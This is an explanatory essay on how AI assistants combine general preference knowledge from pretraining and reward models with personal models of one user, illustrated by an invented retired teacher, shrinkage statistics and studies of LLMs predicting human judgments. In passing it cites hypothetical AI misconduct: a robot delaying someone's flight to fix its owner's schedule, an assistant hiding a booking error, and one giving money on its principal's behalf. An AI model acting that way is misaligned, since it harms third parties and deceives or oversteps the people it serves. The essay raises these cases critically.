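# General knowledge of human preferences and models of the individual user in AI assistants

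## What an assistant can know about people in general and about one person

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for someone. To be useful, it needs some idea of what that person wants. Much of this comes from the model's training text, which records what people buy, complain about, regret and thank each other for, and lets the model guess fairly well what a stranger would like. The rest has to come from the person, through instructions, corrections, past choices or answers to questions. Anyone who builds or evaluates an assistant needs to know how much this personal information adds, and for which people and tasks.

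### How a language model picks up what people like

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model is given a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over a very large share of everything people have written. Pretraining isn't designed to teach preferences, but it is hard to predict how a letter of complaint continues, or what a traveller does after missing a train, without some idea of what people want.

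Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected machines to learn about human preferences from books, films and broadcasts, and from records as old as Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper ingots traded for barley (*Human Compatible*, 2019). He adds that the human record includes propaganda and the ravings of lunatics, so a machine should not take it at face value. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that pretraining plausibly gives present models an early grasp of concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, though a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it.

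Developers usually use human comparisons to train a language model to act on what it knows about people. They show people, called annotators, two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such judgments to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people will like the response. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. The reward model stands in for the annotators, who could never read every response generated during training.

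A number is not yet a choice, and the usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses either one is 50%. A response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance of being chosen, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters. Training searches for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

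The rule does not distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within each person, which matters for anyone with unusual tastes. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer the gentler of two letters and 30 prefer the blunter one. The best-fitting gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators were torn and each picked the gentle letter seven times in ten. A language model trained towards the higher reward leans towards gentle letters for everyone, including people who prefer blunt ones. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which weakens the lean equally for all users. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, treats every technical choice in this process as a choice about fairness, starting with the choice of whom to ask.

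### The principal and her assistant

An assistant's principal is the person it acts for. The word comes from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, has to give an agent, such as an employee, reasons to act in the employer's interest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares robots to such agents but notes that a robot has no interests of its own. Even if this is true, an assistant may still not know what its principal wants.

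The population prior is the set of assumptions about a person's preferences, based on people in general, that a model starts with before it has any information about that person. In statistics, a "prior" is a belief held before seeing the evidence. A personal model is any representation of one principal's preferences. It can be a written note ("no flights") or a set of fitted parameters, and it may be stored in the assistant's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. The personalization gain is the improvement from using a personal model over using the population prior alone.

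In an invented case, a retired teacher has an assistant that books her travel, writes her letters and manages her money. She takes night trains where most people fly, wants her letters blunt, and gives away a third of her pension. On her first day with the assistant, it can rely only on its general knowledge of people.

| Task | What general knowledge settles | What it gets wrong about her |
|---|---|---|
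| Travel | She wants to arrive before the event starts, with time to change trains, under the name on her passport, and to pay once | It ranks the two-hour flight first and counts thirteen hours on a train as a cost |
| Letters | The facts must be right, the letter must reach the right office, and her bank details stay out of it | It opens with a pleasantry, apologises for the trouble and softens the demand |
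| Money | Bills go out on time, fees are worth avoiding, and a stranger who asks for her password gets nothing | It lists the gifts as overspending and proposes a smaller sum |

The middle column could be much longer, because most of the work in booking a journey consists of things that every traveller wants and nobody thinks to mention. An assistant that had to learn them from each principal would be useless for months. Each mistake in the right-hand column is a sensible guess about a stranger, not a malfunction. The teacher is an atypical principal, meaning a person whose preference on the matter at hand is rare in the population. The definition is limited to the matter at hand because a person can be atypical about one thing and ordinary about another. The teacher's preference about aeroplanes is rare, but she wants her train to be on time, as other travellers do.

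The night train and the gifts are preferences about content, or what gets done, while bluntness is a preference about presentation, or the form in which something reaches a reader. An assistant can usually learn preferences about presentation from mistakes that are easy to correct, since she sees the draft and crosses out the apology. Mistakes about content can do more harm, because she may not find out that a gift was never sent until the charity writes to ask. The two kinds can overlap, though. If a nephew asks for a loan, a blunt refusal may close a subject that a gentle one would leave open, in which case the tone is part of what she did.

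Facts about a person also differ from that person's values. A user who took the night train to Vienna in March may equally well be afraid of flying, worried about the climate, saving the price of a hotel, or fond of waking up somewhere else. As long as the night train runs, the assistant can book it without knowing which. If the railway cancels it, the assistant needs to know her reason, because a day train will suit her if she is concerned about the climate but not if she was trying to avoid a hotel bill. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes an official who takes bribes because his salary will not put his children through university. A machine that watches him should conclude that he badly wants his children educated, not that he likes bribes, and it certainly should not start taking bribes itself.

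### Christiano: a rough picture, and questions for the rest

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, when she actually prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. Learning her preference would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano therefore treats knowledge of the individual as a matter of competence, and he considers getting the motive right the more urgent problem.

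Christiano thinks a rough picture of people is very useful because the worst errors are easy to foresee. In *Act based agents* he considers systems that serve their users' short-term preferences, and observes that only "the vaguest understanding of humans" is needed to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. *Corrigibility* (2017) applies the same reasoning to less extreme cases. A corrigible system helps people notice its mistakes, correct them and stay in control. Christiano argues that a system does not need a particularly accurate model of someone to predict that she wants the off button to work and does not want to be lied to. An assistant that knows nothing about the teacher's night trains can still work out that she would object if it hid a booking error from her.

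From there he argues that small errors tend to shrink. A system whose picture of its user is wrong but close to right will still ask her what to do and refrain from manipulating her, and her answers will make the picture more accurate. He describes a large crater of "good enough" behaviour around the right behaviour, and a system only needs to land somewhere inside it.

Christiano also asks for less knowledge than one might expect. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts a system that learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes with one that learns her current aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The ambitious system has to deal with questions on which people are unsure and contradict themselves, and he doubts that a person always "wants" a single thing in such cases. The narrow one looks feasible. The teacher's assistant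 has to know that she wants a berth on Thursday's train, but it doesn't need to know her theory of the good life.

All this seems right about deception and loss of control, but it is less reassuring about Thursday's train. The crater argument relies on the assistant asking when it is unsure. With an atypical principal, the assistant may be quite sure and still wrong, because the population prior strongly favours the flight. Christiano says that whether to ask should depend on how much the decision matters, how confident the assistant is and how annoying the question would be, and he accepts that an aligned assistant can misjudge all of these. The teacher's experience therefore depends on how well the assistant judges them, which his definition of alignment deliberately sets aside.

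### Russell: a model for each person

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He uses "preferences" very broadly, to mean which of two possible future lives a person would choose after watching a film of each in full. He argues that a machine should learn to predict that choice "for each person", and that in principle it could hold billions of separate models.

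People differ, so a single value system for all of them would be wrong for most. The editor Nathan Gardels wrote that humanity has no agreed set of values to give to machines. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field was proposing to install one, and Gardels printed the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. A domestic robot in a vegetarian household needs to predict what vegetarians want for dinner. It can do this without becoming a vegetarian, much as a chef can cook for tastes other than her own.

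Russell argues that machines would not have to build each of the billions of models from nothing, because people's preferences have a great deal in common and machines can share what they learn. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he describes a general prior built from sources such as novels, which the machine refines as it learns that a particular person is a vegan and also voted for Trump. In his book, robots arrive in Berkeley with a broad prior for the American market. A robot in a Green Party household immediately raises its estimate that the family composts and eats no meat, but it can lower the estimate again, because a Green Party member may eat whale and drive a monster truck.

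A few observed choices can quickly outweigh such a prior, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one traveller in twenty prefers night trains, that travellers with this preference take one nine times in ten when they can, and that everybody else takes one only one time in ten. The assistant's initial estimate that the teacher prefers night trains is then 5%. Each night train she chooses multiplies the odds by nine, so the estimate rises to 32% after one such journey, 81% after two and 97% after three.

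Russell's other reason is that uncertainty affects how a machine behaves. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a machine unsure of its principal's preferences should act on the average of the possibilities only if it can get no further evidence. Suppose the right booking is worth 10 to the principal and the wrong one nothing, and there is a 95% chance that she would rather fly. Booking the flight has an expected value of 9.5, and an assistant that treats the average as its fixed goal books it. Asking her first is worth 9.8 if the interruption reduces the value to her by 0.2. The assistant has a reason to ask only if it keeps treating her preference as uncertain. Russell argues that the same uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off.

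Russell also relies on general knowledge, and Christiano also wants the assistant to learn about its user, but they disagree about how much of the person the machine should try to represent and what happens when it misunderstands her. Russell and his colleagues formalise his proposal as an "assistance game", in which the machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano objects that a machine's method of inferring someone's values will inevitably be slightly wrong, and that a machine which defers to her only to serve those inferred values could end up working against her. He would rather it deferred because she wants it to. The danger for the teacher would be an assistant so sure it understood her generosity that it began to give on her behalf.

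Russell does not think fidelity to one person is enough, either. He imagines a robot, Robbie, whose owner has scheduled a meeting on her wedding anniversary. Robbie resolves the conflict by having the plane of the person she is meeting delayed. Other people's preferences have to count too, including those of the people who receive the teacher's blunt letters.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an assistant should follow the norms of the role it fills. It rejects the premise, shared by Christiano and Russell, that preferences are the right target. A good bookkeeper pays the bills, keeps accurate records, questions any transfer that looks like fraud and otherwise sends the client's money where the client directs. An assistant that followed such norms would handle the teacher's gifts correctly without any model of why she makes them, though it would still need to be told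 about the trains.

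## How to define what knowledge of the individual adds

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that defines the personalization gain exactly. The player sees two responses to the same request, A and B, and picks one. A user is then chosen at random, and the player scores if that user prefers the response picked. In a second version, the player learns who the user is before picking. The gain is the difference between the best possible average scores in the two versions.

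### One choice for everyone or one for each person

Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers A to B. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a person may be torn or may answer differently on another day. If E stands for the average over all users, then

best shared choice = max(E z, 1 − E z)

best choice for each user = E max(z, 1 − z)

personalization gain = E max(z, 1 − z) − max(E z, 1 − E z)

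The gain can't exceed 0.5, and it can't be negative because a player who knows the user can always ignore the information. Four invented populations with the same average show that the size of the gain depends on how preferences are spread across people.

| Users | Average z | Shared choice satisfies | Fitted choice satisfies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 always want A and 30 always want B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
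| Everyone wants A 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 75 of 100 want A nine times in ten and 25 want it one time in ten | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Half want A 60% of the time and half want it 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

An ordinary reward model treats all four populations alike. To tell them apart, a developer must record which answers came from the same person, so Barreto and colleagues label each comparison with an anonymous rater number. The developer also needs several answers per person, because a single answer from each of 100 people looks the same for all four populations.

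In the last row, users differ in how strongly they favor A, but all of them are better off with it. Knowing their individual preferences therefore doesn't change what the assistant does, and the gain is zero. When A is the better shared choice, the gain comes entirely from users with z below 0.5, each of whom gains 1 − 2z.

This makes the average gain a poor guide for an atypical principal. In the earlier example, one traveller in twenty usually takes night trains and the rest usually don't. Booking flights for everyone satisfies 86% of travellers, and fitting the choice to each person satisfies 90%. The average gain is only 0.04 because nineteen travellers in twenty gain nothing, while the twentieth gains 0.8. A developer who looks at the average may reasonably leave out the personal model, in which case the assistant will keep booking flights for the retired teacher.

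The gain also depends on which choices go into the test. If everyone preferred the same option in every pair, such as a ticket in the right name over one in the wrong name, the test would show no benefit from personal knowledge. At the other extreme, Barreto and colleagues describe a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An assistant that always gives the majority answer disappoints 49% of users. Choosing at random in proportion to the size of the two groups doesn't help, because it disappoints everyone about half the time.

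The formula assumes the player knows z(h) exactly, so it gives an upper limit. A real assistant has to estimate each user's preferences from a few observations, and it can do worse than the shared choice if it estimates badly. Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree with one another, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and will generally need more training data to reach the same accuracy.

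### Splitting a reward model into a shared part and a personal part

A reward model can be built so that the personal part is separate and a developer can switch it off. Barreto and colleagues score each response on a set of features, which are learned from many people's comparisons, and give each user her own weights on those features. Her reward for a response is the sum of its features multiplied by her weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, go one step further and divide the weights themselves:

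weights of user u = w̄ + δ(u)

The first term, w̄, is the shared direction, which is the combination of features that people in general reward. It is the same for every user. The second term, δ(u), is the personal deviation, which is how user u differs from the shared direction.

Suppose a letter has two features, accuracy and warmth, with shared weights of 2 and 1. The teacher's deviation is 0 on accuracy and −2.5 on warmth, so her own weights are 2 and −1.5. Only the deviation on warmth has to be learned from her, because her weight on accuracy is the shared one. If two letters are equally accurate and one is a point warmer, the shared weights predict a 73% chance that a reader prefers the warmer one. For the teacher, adding her deviation lowers that chance to 18%.

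Setting every deviation to zero leaves a model with only the population prior. Eldagla and colleagues compared this reduced model with the full one to measure what the personal part contributes. On two real datasets, they found no reliable contribution, a result discussed in a later section.

The split is only useful if a deviation can reverse the sign of a weight. Some methods don't allow this. For example, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. The model can then represent a user who cares less about warmth than others do, but it can't represent one who dislikes warmth unless it has a separate feature for bluntness. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on invented users with conflicting tastes. With a single feature, an earlier method that allowed only non-negative weights predicted 51% of choices, no better than guessing, while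 their own method predicted 89%.

### How far to trust a few observations

The next problem is estimating how far a user's preferences deviate from the population's. If the teacher has crossed out one friendly opening, she may dislike them all, or she may have been in a hurry. *IntelligentPooling* (2020), a method for mobile-health apps, uses the same split into population weights and personal deviations, and calculates how much a user's own data should count from two variances.

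Let B be the variance between people, which measures how far their true preferences lie from the population average. Let N be the noise variance, which measures how far a single observation of a person strays from that person's own true preference. After n observations, the noise in her average is N/n. The best combination weights the two sources of information in inverse proportion to their variances, which gives

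weight on her own data = n / (n + N/B)

estimate = weight × her own average + (1 − weight) × population average

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate towards the population average. When the number of observations equals N/B, the person's own data and the population prior get equal weight.

The four populations above illustrate the ratio. In the first, people never contradict themselves, so N is zero and one answer is enough to establish a person's preference. In the second, everyone is alike, so B is zero and personal data gets no weight, however much of it there is. In the third, the between-person variance is 0.12 and the average noise variance is 0.09, so a single answer gets a weight of 0.57. In the fourth, the figures are 0.01 and 0.20, so a person would have to answer twenty times before their own answers got a weight of 0.5.

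The next table compares a preference on which people differ considerably (B = 1) with one on which they hardly differ (B = 0.1). The noise variance is 4 in both cases. The last column is for a person whose true preference is three standard deviations above a population average of zero when B = 1.

| Observations | Weight on own data, B = 1 | Weight on own data, B = 0.1 | Average estimate for a person whose true value is 3 |
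|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 2.25 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 2.7 |

An assistant should therefore learn faster about preferences that vary more from person to person. If people differ widely in how they like their letters, a handful of corrections should change its drafts. One late payment, however, is probably an oversight rather than a preference if nearly everyone wants bills paid on time. Developers have to estimate B and N from data on many people, which requires separating persistent disagreement from noise.

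Marketing researchers use a version of this calculation called hierarchical Bayes, which estimates many tastes at once, along with the population's average and spread, from the same data. It also estimates which tastes go together, so a purchase can shift the estimate of a preference it doesn't directly reveal. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, applied it to 98 shoppers choosing among four brands of yogurt. A model that treated all the shoppers alike correctly predicted 47.6% of their last three purchases, and hierarchical Bayes predicted 74.5%. Its accuracy was 62.4% for shoppers with five to ten recorded purchases and 94.9% for those with more than forty, although people who buy yogurt that often may also have more fixed habits.

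### Why the best rule on average is hard on unusual people

After four observations, with B = 1 and N = 4, the assistant could use the person's own average, the population average, or the combination of the two. Their expected squared errors are as follows.

| Estimate | Averaged over everyone | Person at the population average | Person three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own observations only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
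| Population average only | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Combination | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The combination halves the average error. If preferences follow a bell curve, it is more accurate than observations of the person alone for about 92% of people. The other 8%, whose preferences are unusual, would be better served if the assistant ignored everybody else. But even for them, the combination is far more accurate than the population average alone, which an assistant without a personal model would use.

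The rule goes wrong for the teacher because the assistant can't tell from four observations that her preference is unusually strong. Most people whose four observations average 3 have a milder preference, and chance pushed their results further in the same direction. True preferences in this group average 1.5, so that is the right guess for the group as a whole. Only about one in sixty has a true preference of 3 or more, and the teacher is one of them.

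Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, demonstrated both effects with baseball. They took the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each and predicted their averages for the rest of the season. Their shrinkage rule gave a player's own record a weight of only 0.21. It cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and came closer than the player's own record for 15 of the 18. One of the exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He began at .400, the rule predicted .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

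Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the rule did not use that knowledge. An assistant can look for evidence beyond its few observations of a user, or ask the user directly. Adding up squared errors also lets small improvements in many players' estimates offset a worse estimate for one. A company with a million users may accept that trade-off, but the teacher does not benefit from better service to other people.

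Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the same kind of weight to people who had rated AI responses from 0 to 100. Some used the whole scale and others only part of it, so Raj fitted a correction to each rater and shrank it towards the average correction. The method helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. With about three ratings per person, it did worse than a single correction for everyone, and it did better only with five or more. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters wherever rare, genuinely extreme preferences matter, because the method shrinks corrections most for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

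Raj's result also shows why the definition of gain matters. The corrections made predicted scores more accurate but left each rater's ranking of the responses unchanged. A rater who scores every response ten points lower than other people do still prefers the same one. The gain from these corrections is therefore zero in the game that Barreto and colleagues describe.

How far shrinkage distorts the estimate for an unusual person also depends on the assumed shape of the population. Suppose the average traveller accepts two extra hours to avoid a flight, with a standard deviation of four hours, and the teacher accepts fourteen. The night train takes eleven hours longer than flying. If each journey gives a reading as noisy as those in the tables, an assistant that assumes a bell curve will estimate eight hours for her, on average, after four journeys. Its estimate doesn't pass eleven until the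 thirteenth, and until then it keeps recommending the flight. In the earlier example, an assistant was 97% sure after three journeys that she preferred the train, because it had assumed from the start that there was a distinct group of people who like night trains and only had to work out whether she belonged to it.

Liu and Zhang also suspect that the bell-curve assumption distorts estimates for atypical consumers, and they argue that the distortion is greatest when each person has between 10 and 40 purchases on record. In that range, a method without the assumption clearly beat hierarchical Bayes. The evidence is thin, because five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91% of the overall gap between the methods. Versions of hierarchical Bayes that allowed for several clusters of shoppers did no better on these data than the version with a single bell curve.

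### How the stakes change the answer

So far the gain has counted every satisfied user equally. If U(a, h) is the value of action a to user h, the same definition becomes

gain = E max U(a, h) − max E U(a, h)

where each maximum is over the possible actions. Suppose that one user in twenty wants blunt letters and one in twenty wants her assistant to send large gifts without objecting. If a letter in the wrong tone costs such a user 1 and a blocked gift costs her 50, the gain from knowing who she is comes to 0.05 for letters and 2.5 for gifts. The share of dissatisfied people is identical.

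High stakes for a minority can also change which shared choice is best. Suppose a caterer knows that 95 guests in 100 would each lose 1 unit of value if the salad had no nuts, while the other five are allergic and would each lose 50 if it did. The average loss per guest is 2.5 with nuts and 0.95 without, so the best single salad has no nuts, even though 95% of guests would prefer them. If the caterer learns who is allergic, the other 95 guests benefit because they can be served nuts.

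Health economists call this quantity the expected value of individualized care. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes it as the benefit lost when a treatment is chosen for the best expected outcome in the population rather than in the individual patient. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, estimated it for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States, who differ in how they value the quality of life after each treatment. Choosing the most cost-effective treatment for each patient was worth about $70 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for identifying the treatment that was most cost-effective on average. The value almost disappeared when insurance kept the relative costs of treatments out of the decision, so the result depends heavily on which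 costs the calculation includes.

Stakes also affect the choice of estimation rule. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, warn that rules with good average performance may "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". They develop a compromise from the 1950s that chooses the rule with the lowest average error among those that keep the expected error below a set limit for every possible person. When the population follows a bell curve, a close approximation is to shrink estimates as usual near the middle but never move anyone's estimate by more than a fixed amount. If this cap is half a standard deviation, the teacher's estimate after four journeys averages about twelve extra hours instead of eight, which is enough for the assistant to book the night train.

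Efron and Morris tried such a cap on the baseball players. It reduced the largest expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected savings from shrinkage. Clemente's prediction rose to .351, close to his actual .346. But the cap also kept predictions closer to unlucky starts. Thurman Munson started at .178 and finished at .316, and the capped rule predicted .218 for him, while ordinary shrinkage predicted .244. With the cap, the teacher's assistant would mistake more one-off choices for settled preferences. That does little harm if the result is an overly blunt letter, but a lot if the assistant repeats a large gift that she meant to make only once.

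## Testing what a language model already knows about typical preferences

Before building a personal model, a developer can measure how well the population prior predicts people's judgments without one. The developer collects judgments from a sample of people, then asks a language model to predict the average answer to each question, with no information about any user. The model's error is hard to interpret without knowing how well people predict one another. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) points out that people's beliefs about what others think are often inaccurate, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

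### Everyday manners

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, eating or talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus ride, a church service or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. Even a perfect forecast would have been off by about a quarter of a point, because each average came from only about 40 ratings.

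GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants, and three later models beat at least 96% of them. But the comparison favors the models, because Strimling and colleagues asked them to predict the average and asked the participants for their own ratings. If a participant knows that most people dislike singing on buses but doesn't mind it herself, her honest rating counts as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that ratings of appropriateness mostly reflect a shared norm rather than personal taste, but they agree that a direct comparison would give models and participants the same task.

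Each participant's ratings differed from the average by more than 0.68 points, partly because of noise, so a model that predicted the average perfectly would still be off by more than 0.68 points for every participant.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Across all scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a developer who checks one model's guess against another's will miss some errors.

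Before researchers commonly asked models directly, they looked for this knowledge in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. One experiment used ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments that includes thousands of pairs of everyday events, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. The experimenters found the single direction along which the embeddings of the pairs varied most, and used people's answers only to decide which end of it was pleasant. A pair's position along this direction identified the more pleasant event 73.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on the full set of labelled examples. The 73.7% is somewhat inflated because it was the best result from several models and phrasings. Still, it suggests that models represented the difference between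 pleasant and unpleasant events before anyone trained them to identify it.

### Moral judgments and the reasons behind them

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. A correlation only measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be close to 1 even if the model exaggerates every rating. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes Matthew Grizzard's comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human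 averages took 57 different values.

A model that exaggerates how strongly people prefer one letter to another still ranks the two letters in the same order, so the exaggeration matters mainly when an assistant has to weigh a small discourtesy against a large saving.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that Dillion's scenarios were too similar to text the models had already seen. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios, which greatly altered their meaning. Then 374 people and four models rated the scenarios from −4 to +4. The models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original wording, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. The changes shifted people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, and the models' by 0.4 to 1.25.

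| Original scenario | Changed to | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps for stray cats | For rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

A person with unusual wishes often makes requests that differ from common ones by only a word or two. A model that overlooks the difference will do what most people would have wanted. All four models are based on systems from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not fail to the same degree. Developers can still use the method to test an assistant on its own tasks, by changing one decisive word in a routine request.

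A model can also agree with people's moral verdict on someone but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it. They compared five models with two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. In the smaller group, people rated the physician's character 1.2 points higher on a six-point scale if the physician reported the fraud, and every model's rating also rose. But people did not think a physician who reported it was more concerned with helping others, while all five models rated that motive higher, by between 0.65 and 3.5 points. People also saw more hostility towards a colleague in a physician who reported the fraud, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

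An assistant may learn that its user approves of reporting a billing error but still misjudge whether she would want her name on the complaint.

The models' errors are also systematic. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares model ratings of moral violations with an earlier human survey. The models ranked the violations roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. Such a prior will suit some groups of people better than others, as the next section discusses.

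### Predicting the average result of an experiment

Social-science experiments are a harder test because the model has to predict how people's answers or behaviour will change. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and measure the difference in average responses, called the treatment effect. An assistant makes a similar prediction when it chooses the wording of a letter requesting a refund.

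*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) is the largest test of this kind, covering 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It uses GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each message, and compares the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version with slightly different data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the two. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which is a more demanding standard than a single forecaster. Its accuracy held up on studies that had not been published when its training data ended, so it wasn't simply remembering results. But it overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according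 to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

Current models are better at predicting the size of an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked for the size of each effect. She used only results that became public after each model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. On 862 effects from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. Vivalt also asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it about that often. The models gave wider ranges for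 effects that turned out to be harder to predict. This calibration matters for an assistant that has to decide when to ask its principal, although a model can be well calibrated about averages and still be overconfident about one person.

Models have also had some success predicting group decisions and behaviour outside surveys. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups discussing foreign policy, and the treatment effect had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy, but did worse on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

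All these forecasts concern the average person. Models have been less accurate about how an effect depends on circumstances or on who is responding. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they recovered 76% of the main effects (the average effect of one factor) but only 47% of the interactions (where the effect of one factor depends on another). *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions also correlated weakly with differences in effects by gender or ethnicity. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may have improved on this too, but a good score on averages cannot establish that they have. An assistant needs to predict these differences to serve an individual user well.

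### Where the population prior comes from

A reward model is made by training an existing language model, called the base model, on human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that what the reward model favours depends a good deal on the choice of base model, so the human comparisons don't fully determine it.

Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four used a base model from Google's Gemma family and six used one from Meta's Llama family. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for each of a long list of possible answers. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Psychologists had already sorted the words into two groups.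 Agency words, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others.

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized. The ten words with the highest rewards included an average of five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based models. Love and friendship ranked high in both families, but freedom and opportunity reached the top ten only in the Llama-based models.

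To find out where the difference began, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to the same words. They found the same difference in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only been pretrained, so it was there before any reward model training.

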